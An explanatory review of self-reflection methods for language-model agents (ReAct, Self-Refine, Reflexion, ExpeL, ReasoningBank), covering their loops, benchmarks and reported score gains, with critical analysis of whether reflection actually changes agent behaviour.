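# Self-reflection in language-model agents: ReAct, Self-Refine, Reflexion and whether reflection changes behaviour

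## What it means for an agent to reflect, and for reflection to work

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Since 2022, researchers have tried to improve such agents by having them write about their own work. In ReAct, the agent writes out its reasoning between actions. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed writes an explanation of the failure before trying again. In this literature, a reflection is text in which a model assesses its own output or past actions to guide a later step or attempt.

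An agent can easily write a reflection, but whether the reflection changes what the agent does next depends on how the agent operates, who or what judges its attempts, and what it means for reflection to "work".

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a programmer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. The program puts the task and everything that has happened so far into the model's input, the prompt. The model writes an action, such as "go to desk 1". The program carries out the action in some environment (a game, a website, a code interpreter), adds the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. A trial, which many papers call an "episode", is one complete run from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit. Its trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and results.

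Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes one step of the loop as two equations. With the notation slightly rearranged, they are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ; θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, xₜ the latest input, gₜ the current goals, and Mₜ the agent's stored memory. R retrieves whatever seems relevant from that memory. After the action, U updates the memory using the environment's reply oₜ and any reward rₜ. θ denotes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any given text. It has no time index because nothing in the loop changes it.

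A reflection can affect the next action only if the program stores it in memory and later copies it into the prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as improving agents "not by updating weights" but through language. Writing "the lamp is on desk 1" does not change the agent's weights, so if the program drops the sentence, the next trial starts without that information. Even if the sentence stays, it is only one piece of text among many, and the model may or may not act differently because of it.

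Shinn and colleagues give an example of reflection working as intended. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial it finds the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stands, but takes the mug to desk 2 and twice tries to use a lamp that is not there. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. The diagnosis is arguably a bit off, since the agent had overlooked a lamp in front of it rather than searched in the wrong order, but the reflection includes the one fact the agent needed, the lamp's location.

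### Evaluators and feedback

Before an agent can reflect on a failure, something has to judge the attempt. This evaluator may be an answer key, a set of program tests, a hand-written rule or another call to a language model. For household tasks, one evaluator Shinn and colleagues used was a simple rule that makes the agent stop and reflect if it repeats the same action and gets the same reply for more than three cycles, or takes more than thirty actions.

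The source of the judgement matters a great deal. External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model, such as a test result or a tool's reply. Oracle feedback is external feedback drawn from the correct answer. Without outside information, the model has only its own judgement, a setting that *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named intrinsic self-correction. The paper also points out that using an oracle is odd, because someone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. An oracle also helps by stopping the process as soon as the answer is right, so the agent cannot spoil a good answer.

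A single method can fall on both sides of this line. The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes Reflexion's question-answering experiments as oracle set-ups, because the agent's answer is checked against the reference answer to decide whether it tries again. It classes the household and programming experiments as using external feedback, which comes from the game and a code interpreter respectively. An agent in real use could have a code interpreter but not the reference answers.

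### Four test environments

The same few benchmarks recur throughout this research.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores into a text game with six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it in a certain place. The usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not appear in training. When an action fails, the agent receives only the reply "Nothing happens".

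*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before an album came out, so the solver must first identify the member and then find his earlier band.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. When the agent buys something, a formula scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well its type, attributes, options and price fit the request.

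*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for a short Python function. A function counts as correct if it passes unit tests, which run it on known inputs.

Some of these environments give much more information about a failure than others. A failed unit test can show the exact input on which the program went wrong. The message "Nothing happens" can mean either that an object is missing or that the agent's hand is full, and a HotpotQA agent learns only that its answer was wrong. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, argue that this difference explains many bad reflections, because a model that has to explain a bare pass or fail makes up a plausible but false story.

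### From a failure to a different action

For a reflection to help in the intended way, six things have to go right in a row. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, a benchmark for reflection, test the first three separately under the names detection, localisation and diagnosis. The rest concern what happens to the diagnosis afterwards. The chain can break at any point:

1. The agent must notice the failure. A Reflexion programming agent writes its own unit tests, and if a wrong program happens to pass them, the agent hands it in and never reflects.
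2. It must locate the step that went wrong. In a case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an ALFWorld agent fills its only hand with a towel at the start, and sixteen steps later describes its trouble as not having found a way to clean.
3. It must diagnose the cause. Dixit and colleagues found an agent, built on GPT-3.5, whose task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine and whose fourteen reflections all concerned a tomato and a microwave.
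4. It must state a usable lesson. Many WebShop reflections in the same study amount to "I clicked the wrong item", with no word on whether the size, the colour or the price was wrong.
5. The program must keep the lesson and retrieve it. Reflexion's ALFWorld agent holds on to its last three reflections, so after four failures the lesson of the first trial has gone.
6. The agent must act on it. With "the lamp is on desk 1" in its prompt, an agent may still start by opening drawers; Du notes that agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve.

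Reflection can often fail even when each of its six steps is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time. In practice, some steps are much less reliable than others. In about 94% of recorded trials in *BenchTrace*, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B correctly judged whether anything had gone wrong, but they succeeded at all three of noticing, locating and diagnosing in fewer than 30%.

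A broken chain can also do harm. Du identifies self-reinforcing error as the main danger. If an agent wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting, it will avoid that setting and never collect the evidence that would correct its conclusion. According to Dixit and colleagues, the agent with the tomato received the correct task description at the start of every trial and still pursued the wrong task.

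### Four meanings of "works"

An agent can also succeed on a later trial even if the chain has broken. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt differs from the first even when nothing else has changed, and sometimes it succeeds by chance. The claim that reflection works therefore needs to be split into separate claims.

In the weakest sense, reflection works if the score rises. Many studies, including Shinn and colleagues' work on ALFWorld, count a task as solved once any trial has succeeded, so the score cannot fall as trials are added. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 20%, four tries give a 59% chance. Chen and colleagues showed how large this effect can be without reflection. Codex, an early code-writing model, solved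 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each when only one had to pass the tests.

A stronger claim is that the score rises more than it would with a plain retry. Testing this requires a second agent that gets the same number of trials and the same evaluator but writes no reflection. Kamoi and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two claims. Some show that the final answer is better than the first, which does not show whether another use of the same effort would have done better.

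Reflection should also stop the agent from repeating the failure it reflected on. The score does not reliably show whether this happens, because an agent may avoid its old mistake and then fail at something else, or keep making the mistake in most trials and succeed in the others. *BenchTrace*, by Huang and colleagues, therefore reports the score alongside a failure avoidance rate, which is the share of test cases in which the agent does not repeat a specified earlier failure.

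The most demanding claim is that the agent's behaviour depends on the content of the reflection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, call this experience faithfulness. They test it by replacing a lesson in the prompt with an irrelevant one or with meaningless symbols, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and checking whether the agent behaves differently. One system they studied, ReasoningBank, puts short lessons from past trials into the prompt but no past trajectories. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, removing the lessons lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols made hardly any difference. The presence of the text seems to have helped, rather than the advice in it. An agent that follows a false lesson is also faithful in this sense, and may do worse as a result.

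An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. An agent attempts ten household tasks and solves four. In the other six, it picks up the wrong object and then cannot take the right one because its hand is full. After each failure it writes, "I should search the room more carefully." It retries the six tasks and solves two, raising its score from four to six out of ten. In the four it fails, it has filled its hand with the wrong object again. The experimenters then rerun the second attempts without the note, and two succeed. When they replace the note with a sentence about the weather, the agent also solves two and fails four in the old way. The reflection contributed nothing to the higher score, which rose because the agent happened to reach for the right object first on two of the tasks.

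In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. The models were told not to copy existing items. They then explained why their failed items had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but items that had already passed stayed in the count, so the share could not have fallen. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as before, compared with about 75% expected by chance given how common each type of failure was. Simply asking the models to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, worked somewhat better.

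The evidence has two weaknesses. Three of the eight models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also judged all the items, including their own, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human checkers. The researchers also did not test whether changing the advice would change the second attempt, so the experiment cannot establish whether the models used what they had written at all.

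## How ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion work

ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion all use prompts and ordinary program code to direct a language model whose weights stay fixed. One method can contain another. For example, the Reflexion agent for household tasks is a ReAct agent with a memory added.

### ReAct: thoughts between actions

By 2022, researchers had developed chain-of-thought prompting, which made a language model write out its reasoning before it answered, using only what it had learned in training. Other systems had a model choose actions without writing any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two approaches.

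The formal change is small. Let A be the set of actions that an environment accepts, such as "go to desk 1", and L the set of all possible texts. A ReAct agent chooses from the enlarged set

Â = A ∪ L

Yao and colleagues call a choice from L a thought. A thought does nothing in the environment and gets no reply. It only lengthens the context, which is the text the model receives at its next step:

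cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Here cₜ is the context so far and âₜ is the thought. The model picks its next action on the basis of the whole context, so the thought can change that action. As a program, the method looks like this:

```
context = worked examples + task
repeat until the agent finishes or runs out of steps:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output is an action:
        append environment(output) to context
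```

The prompt contains a few complete example trajectories written by a person, and the model continues in the same format, a technique called few-shot prompting. For HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues took six training questions and wrote out the thoughts, actions and observations that lead to each answer. The model was PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and it could take three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if the article does not exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page. "Finish" submits an answer.

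One of the six examples is a question about the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. The first thought is a plan to look up the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The search result does not mention an eastern sector, so the next thought is that this is missing and needs a lookup, which turns up the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name covers two different regions. The next thought is to search for the High Plains in the United States, and the resulting page contains the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

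In ReAct's question-answering prompts, a thought comes before every action. ALFWorld tasks can take more than fifty steps, so their prompts include thoughts only at some steps, and the model decides when to write one. In these thoughts, the model breaks the goal into parts, records that a part is done, chooses the next part, or guesses where an object is.

Some thoughts assess what the agent has just done, as when the agent corrects its own search in the Colorado example. But ReAct has no separate reflection step and never requires the agent to review its work. It also has no evaluator to signal that a trial has failed. When a trial ends, the program discards the context, so a second trial would start from the same prompt as the first.

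An agent that writes thoughts can also get stuck within a trial. Yao and colleagues describe a frequent failure in which the agent repeats the same thoughts and actions. They suspect the cause is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's results to the similarity between the worked examples and the task rather than to the thoughts.

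### Self-Refine: draft, criticise, rewrite

Self-Refine does without an environment. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, designed it for tasks that end in one piece of text or code, such as a reply in a conversation, an acronym for a paper's title or a faster version of a program. The same model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each job:

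y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

M is the model, x the input, yₜ the draft after t rewrites and fbₜ the feedback on it. The three p's are the prompts, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. The loop is short:

```
draft = model(generation prompt, input)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    feedback = model(feedback prompt, input, draft)
    if stop(feedback, t): return draft
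    draft = model(refinement prompt, input,
                  all drafts and feedback so far)
```

Depending on the task, Self-Refine stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score. The rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, which Madaan and colleagues hope will keep the model from repeating mistakes. The feedback prompt includes only the latest draft, so the model could object in round three to a change it asked for in round two.

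In one example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N with a loop. The model criticises the loop as slow, recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it. Madaan and colleagues want all feedback to be "actionable", meaning it names a change to make, and "specific", meaning it identifies the part of the draft to change. They try to get such feedback by showing the model examples of it. The examples in the generation prompt are pairs of inputs and outputs. Those in the feedback prompt also include feedback on each output, and those in the refinement prompt add an improved output as well.

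The quality of these examples depends on the people who wrote them. For acronyms, the feedback gives up to five points for each of five qualities, including how easy the acronym is to pronounce and how well known it is. One refinement example replaces CSCE with CSCLE and raises the total from 20 to 23. Only the rating for being well known goes up, from 2 to 5, yet the comment beside the 5 still describes CSCLE as "not a well-known acronym". A model that imitates this example may learn to give the second draft more points even when it is no better.

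Several of the prompts are also worded as if the draft has a fault. The prompts for program speed ask why the code is slow, and the maths prompt says that the code contains an error and asks what it is. Even so, ChatGPT's feedback in maths was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. This wording therefore does not seem to ensure that the model notices a failure, which is the first step at which reflection can fail.

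The program does not always follow the general method. For conversation, the feedback rates each reply on ten qualities, and the program returns the rewrite with the highest total instead of the last one. It excludes the original draft from this comparison, so it returns a rewrite even when the first draft scored best. For maths, the paper's main text treats outside help in spotting wrong answers as a separate experiment, but an appendix describes using the correct answer to decide when the loop moves on. If the main experiment did the same, it relied on oracle feedback as well as self-criticism.

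After returning a draft, the program starts the next input without the earlier history. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore classifies Self-Refine as test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each answer after training is over. The natural comparison is then with other ways of using the same computation, such as writing several independent drafts and picking one.

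### Reflexion: notes for the next trial

Reflexion carries text from one trial to the next. Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model receives the trajectory and the score and writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which goes into the actor's memory. The paper calls all three components models, though the evaluator can be a few lines of ordinary code. In symbols, the update after trial t is:

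rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ)

srₜ = Mₛᵣ(τₜ, rₜ, mem)

mem ← the last Ω entries of (mem, srₜ)

Here τₜ is the trajectory, rₜ the score and srₜ the reflection. Ω is usually between one and three, because the models of 2023 could accept only short prompts. The whole procedure is:

```
memory = empty
repeat:
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score is a pass or no trials remain: stop
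    reflection = reflector(trajectory, score, memory)
    append reflection to memory; keep the last 1 to 3
    reset the environment
```

The memory holds reflections instead of old trajectories. A trajectory in ALFWorld may take dozens of steps, while a reflection may be only a few sentences long, so the reflection model has to pick out what matters. If it leaves out an object's location, the agent has to find the object again in the next trial.

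The evaluator differs from task to task, and it affects what the reflection model has to explain. ALFWorld signals only that a task is complete, so the program needs another way to decide that a trial has failed. Shinn and colleagues tried asking a language model and also tried the simple rule described earlier, which ends a trial when the agent keeps repeating itself or takes more than thirty actions. The repetition test catches the kind of loop that Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct. Neither the repetition test nor the action limit takes the goal into account, so an agent that is one step from success after thirty actions fails the trial, and the reflection model must then explain the failure even though the agent was only slow.

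For programming tasks, the evaluator is a set of unit tests that the agent writes itself. The model writes each test with a description, and the program discards any that are not valid code and keeps up to six. If the function fails any of them, the agent reflects and tries again, keeping only one reflection in memory. A self-written test can itself be wrong, so the agent may reflect on a fault that its function does not have. Shinn and colleagues consider this less serious than a faulty function that passes, because the agent may recognise the bad test and leave the code alone, whereas a pass ends the loop.

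The programming prompt for the next attempt contains the failed function, the test results and the reflection, in that order, followed by an instruction to write an improved version. The agent can therefore fix a bug from the test results even if the reflection is useless. The self-reflection model's instruction is less clear because the paper's appendix repeats the actor's instruction under that model's heading. This is probably a copying mistake, since the repeated instruction asks for improved code and refers to a reflection that already exists.

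### The "semantic gradient"

Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient, the quantity that drives most machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model's weights θ after each batch of trials:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

J is the average reward the model earns, α is the step size, and the gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. Reflexion describes a reflection as a "semantic" gradient because it gives the agent a concrete direction in which to improve.

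A score of zero shows that a trial failed, but not which of, say, thirty actions caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In a reflection, the agent can identify a particular action, trace later errors back to it and suggest an alternative. Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as the model's weights together with its memory. Under that definition, a reflection can also change the policy.

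But the weights stay fixed, so clearing the memory puts the agent back where it started. A reflection also has no mathematical connection to the score. In gradient-based training, a small enough step along the exact gradient does not lower the average reward. Real training uses rough estimates of the gradient, but their errors tend to cancel out over many trials. A reflection is a language model's guess about a single trial, and a wrong guess stays in the prompt until newer reflections push it out. Nothing like a step size limits its effect, so one sentence might overturn the agent's whole plan or change nothing.

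Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that Reflexion has no formal guarantee of success. They also warn that the agent can get stuck in a mediocre strategy, as seemed to happen in their WebShop trials.

### The mug and the desk lamp

The mug-and-lamp example from the previous section shows how hard it is to tell which part of a reflection did the work.

At the start of the first trial, the agent writes that it must find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. After it takes the mug from desk 1, it only has to switch on the lamp in front of it to complete the task. Instead it writes that it needs to find a lamp and will begin with desk 1. It enters "go to desk 1" and gets the reply "Nothing happens", presumably because it is already there. At desk 2 it writes that it has found a lamp, although the game lists none there.

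In its reflection, the agent concludes that it searched in the wrong order, recalls the lamp's location, and plans to go to desk 1, find the lamp and then look for the mug. It mentions neither the lamp it overlooked nor the one it made up.

At desk 1 in the second trial, the agent writes the same plan, word for word, as in the first trial, which was to find the mug and then the lamp. It takes the mug, writes the plan again and turns on the lamp. The agent succeeds with the same search order that it had blamed for the failure in its reflection.

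In the second trial, the agent clearly used the lamp's location, which would explain why it went to desk 1 and why it did not wander off once it had the mug. There is no sign that it used the diagnosis. Shinn and colleagues nevertheless present the case as an example of the agent recognising that it searched in the wrong order and correcting its reasoning.

The diagnosis alone might still have helped. An agent told to look for the lamp first might well have started with the desks, since they came first on its own list of likely places for a lamp. It could then have found both objects at desk 1, even though the advice misdescribed the original mistake. A plain retry might also have worked, since the first trial came so close. Finding out what the agent needed would require running the second trial many times, sometimes with only the fact, sometimes with only the diagnosis and sometimes with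 neither.

In another transcript from the same paper, a HotpotQA question asks for the best-known role, in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*, of an actor who starred in the television film *Grown-Ups*. In the first trial, the agent looks up the film and gets a cast list that includes Sam Kelly. It then searches for the sitcom, moves on to its leading actor, Gorden Kaye, who is not on the list, and wrongly answers with Kaye's role. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. In the second trial, it looks up Sam Kelly and gets the answer right. According to the caption, the agent used reflection to determine a better search method, but following the advice would have repeated the search that led to its first wrong answer.

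### From one task to many

The lamp's location helped because Reflexion gives the agent the same room again, with the same objects in the same places. It would not have helped in any other room. A lesson such as "check everything on the list before moving on" could have helped elsewhere, but the agent did not write one. Later methods try to produce such lessons and share them across tasks.

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) separates practice from use. The agent first works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion, retrying those it fails, and the program stores every trajectory. A language model then goes through these trajectories and builds up a list of general rules, called insights. Finally, the agent gets a single attempt at each new task.

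```
for each training task:
    run Reflexion and store every trajectory
for each failure paired with a success on the same task,
and each group of successes on different tasks:
    model edits the list of rules
for each new task:
    run ReAct once, with all the rules and
    the most similar successful trajectories
```

The model edits the list with four commands, which add a rule, rewrite one, vote for one or vote against one. Each rule starts with a count of two. Rewriting it or voting for it adds one, voting against it subtracts one, and the program deletes the rule when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues introduced the votes because even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices that lead to a misleading rule. The model can vote such a rule off the list if it recognises the rule as bad when it sees later trajectories.

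In one ALFWorld case, a plain ReAct agent searched drawers, countertops and cabinets for a pan and ran out of time. An agent with a rule produced by ExpeL, to consider what an item is and how people normally use it, went to the stove burners first and found the pan there. The rule appears to have changed the agent's behaviour, but ExpeL also puts whole successful trajectories into the prompt, and one of those could have suggested the stove.

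ExpeL uses reflections during practice but leaves them out when writing the rules. Zhao and colleagues tried including them on HotpotQA, with GPT-3.5 as the acting model and GPT-4 writing the rules. The success rate fell from 39% to 29%, about the same as the 28% for plain ReAct. They suggest that some reflections contained made-up claims that misled the model writing the rules. Comparing a failure with a later success gives that model a record of what worked, which a reflection alone lacks.

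ReasoningBank does away with the practice phase. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, consider an agent that receives a stream of different tasks, such as requests on a shopping site, and never learns the correct answers. It must judge its own attempts and pick up lessons as it goes:

```
for each task in the stream:
    lessons = those stored with the most similar past task
    trajectory = ReAct-style agent(task, lessons)
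    verdict = model judges success or failure
    new lessons = model explains the verdict (at most 3)
    store the task, trajectory and new lessons
```

The same language model acts, judges and writes the lessons. It writes down why the approach worked after a success, or what went wrong and how to prevent it after a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short text with the advice. The program measures how similar tasks are by converting each task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists.

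In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looks only at a table of recent orders and gives the date of the latest one. With a stored lesson about checking the full history, it opens the complete list of orders and finds the earliest.

On shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether an attempt had succeeded about 73% of the time, so it sometimes had to explain why a failed attempt had succeeded. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that the agent's success rate hardly changed when the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. They interpret this as robustness, and the lessons may be useful even when the verdict behind them is wrong. The result could equally mean that the agent doesn't depend much on what the lessons contain.

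Wrong lessons can also last longer in ReasoningBank than in the other methods. A Reflexion agent drops a bad reflection after a few more failures, and ExpeL can remove a bad rule by downvoting it. ReasoningBank adds every new lesson and deletes nothing, which Ouyang and colleagues chose to keep the design simple. The agent sees only a few lessons at a time, though. On the shopping tasks, it did best with the lessons from one past task, and its success rate fell steadily as the number of past tasks rose to four.

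The prompts also differ in how strongly they urge the agent to use the lessons. The ReasoningBank prompt tells it to use them when they seem relevant, and to discuss at every step whether to apply each one. When Zhao and colleagues moved rules from HotpotQA to a fact-checking task, their prompt called it "MANDATORY" to follow them as closely as possible. That might help if the agent would otherwise ignore good advice, but it also makes bad advice more harmful.

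Both systems lose some useful detail to make lessons shareable. ExpeL's instructions forbid any mention of particular trials in the rules, and the lessons in ReasoningBank are meant not to be tied to a particular website or request. These restrictions make sense for lessons that have to work elsewhere, but they would also have ruled out "the lamp is on desk 1", the one sentence in the mug example that the agent visibly used.

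| Method | When the model reflects | What it goes on | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No separate step; some thoughts during a trial assess progress | Replies from the environment | Nothing after the trial |
| Self-Refine | After each draft | Its own criticism; for maths, possibly also the correct answer | Drafts and feedback, until the program returns an answer |
| Reflexion | After each failed trial | A pass or fail from an answer key, a hand-written rule, a language model or self-written tests | The last one to three reflections, for retries of the same task |
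| ExpeL | After failed practice trials, then over all stored trajectories | Known successes and failures on training tasks | A list of rules and a store of successful trajectories, for all later tasks |
| ReasoningBank | After every task, whether it succeeded or failed | A language model's verdict, without the correct answer | Every lesson, for later tasks that resemble the original |

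## Score gains in the original papers and later re-runs

The original ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion papers report higher scores on most of the tasks they test, along with several failures. The experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and today's models are much stronger, so the differences between conditions matter more than the absolute scores.

### ReAct with and without thoughts

To test whether thoughts help an agent, Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the worked examples in the ReAct prompt and kept the actions, which produced an agent that acted without writing any reasoning. They also made a version that reasoned but could not look anything up. They ran both versions and the full ReAct agent on PaLM-540B.

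On HotpotQA, ReAct's answers exactly matched the reference for 27.4% of questions, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone without Wikipedia but above the 25.7% for acting alone. On FEVER, where the model must label claims as supported, refuted or not settled by Wikipedia, ReAct scored highest at 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

The gains were larger in tasks with many steps. For each type of ALFWorld task, Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories and made six prompts by pairing them in different orders. Over the 134 test tasks, ReAct solved 71% with its best prompt, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. Acting alone solved 45% with its best prompt. The thoughts clearly helped, but the choice of prompt changed ReAct's score by up to 23 points, almost as much as the 26-point gap between the two methods' best scores. On 500 WebShop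 requests, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting alone and 59.6% for human experts.

The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered too. In another ALFWorld version, the thoughts only described the state of the room and what the agent still had to do, and the best prompt solved 53% of tasks. These agents often misjudged whether they had finished part of the task and had trouble working out where an object was likely to be.

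Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, against 16% for reasoning alone. This category includes loops in which the agent repeats its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the agent struggled to find a different approach. So the thoughts helped the agent plan, but were much less dependable at helping it recover from problems.

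### Self-Refine on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues compared first drafts with outputs refined through up to four rounds of feedback and rewriting. Each table cell gives the score before and after refinement. "GPT-3.5" refers to the older text-davinci-003 and "ChatGPT" to gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
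| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 set concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

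These numbers come from two kinds of scoring. For maths, code speed and the set concepts, an automatic check scores each output. For conversation, sentiment and acronyms, a judge picks the better of the competing outputs. In the conversation row, the two figures in each cell add up to 100, which suggests that they are shares of wins in direct comparisons. If so, refinement that changed nothing would give 50 and 50, and the "49.2%" improvement for GPT-4 means that the refined reply won about three comparisons in four. GPT-4 was also the judge, and its preferences correlated with people's at 71% on this task.

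The sentiment scores are also hard to interpret. First drafts score between 3.8 and 11.4 in the main results, but average 33.9 across the same three models in a separate round-by-round measurement, so the two sets of scores almost certainly use different measures. The main results show a gain of more than 20 points, while the round-by-round average rises by less than 3, to 36.8 after the third rewrite.

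Refinement added at most 0.2 percentage points to the share of maths problems solved. Madaan and colleagues blame the feedback, because the models seldom noticed that an answer was wrong. When an outside source told the model that its answer was incorrect, the gains exceeded 5 points. Refinement may have done so well on the sentence-writing task because one missing concept out of thirty required is much easier to spot than a wrong step in a plausible calculation.

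Another experiment had the model rewrite its draft after no feedback, generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") or specific feedback (such as "avoid repeated calculations in the for loop"). ChatGPT made 23.9% of programs faster in its first drafts, 24.8% after rewriting without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. Rewriting without feedback therefore accounts for 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gain. For acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 48.0 with no feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. The difference was much larger for sentiment reversal, where ChatGPT scored 0 with no feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 43.2 with specific feedback.

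Madaan and colleagues also asked people to compare a refined output with four separate ChatGPT drafts, and they preferred the refined output to all four. This is a harder test than beating a single draft, but it does not equalise the number of model calls, since four full rounds of refinement take nine calls, counting the first draft.

Self-Refine did not work with Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. The model often failed to write feedback in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied usable feedback themselves, the model often repeated its earlier output or made up a conversation instead of acting on the feedback.

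### Reflexion over repeated trials

Shinn and colleagues gave a GPT-3 agent up to twelve trials at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Using a hand-written rule for when to give up on a trial, the agent solved 130 tasks (97%). A ReAct agent that also retried after failures but wrote no reflections scored 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

This comparison is much more informative than a before-and-after score because both agents could retry. Without reflection, the agent often acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. Shinn and colleagues found that reflection removed almost all such cases. However, Dixit and colleagues later found badly mistaken reflections in an agent's logs, so one cannot safely assume that each success came from a correct diagnosis.

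On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised a ReAct agent's share of correct answers from 30% to 55% with text-davinci-003, from 26% to 38% with ChatGPT and from 39% to 51% with GPT-4. When the agent received the relevant Wikipedia passages and only had to reason, the scores rose from 60% to 77%, from 57% to 71% and from 68% to 80%, respectively. The oldest model, text-davinci-003, gained the most in both tests, although Shinn and colleagues describe self-correction as an ability that emerges in stronger models.

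These gains relied on oracle feedback, since the answer key determined which questions the agent retried. Shinn and colleagues report that the baseline agents could also retry but never solved a question they had failed the first time. This is odd because the models picked their words partly at random and had dozens of failed questions to retry, which should have produced at least a few lucky successes.

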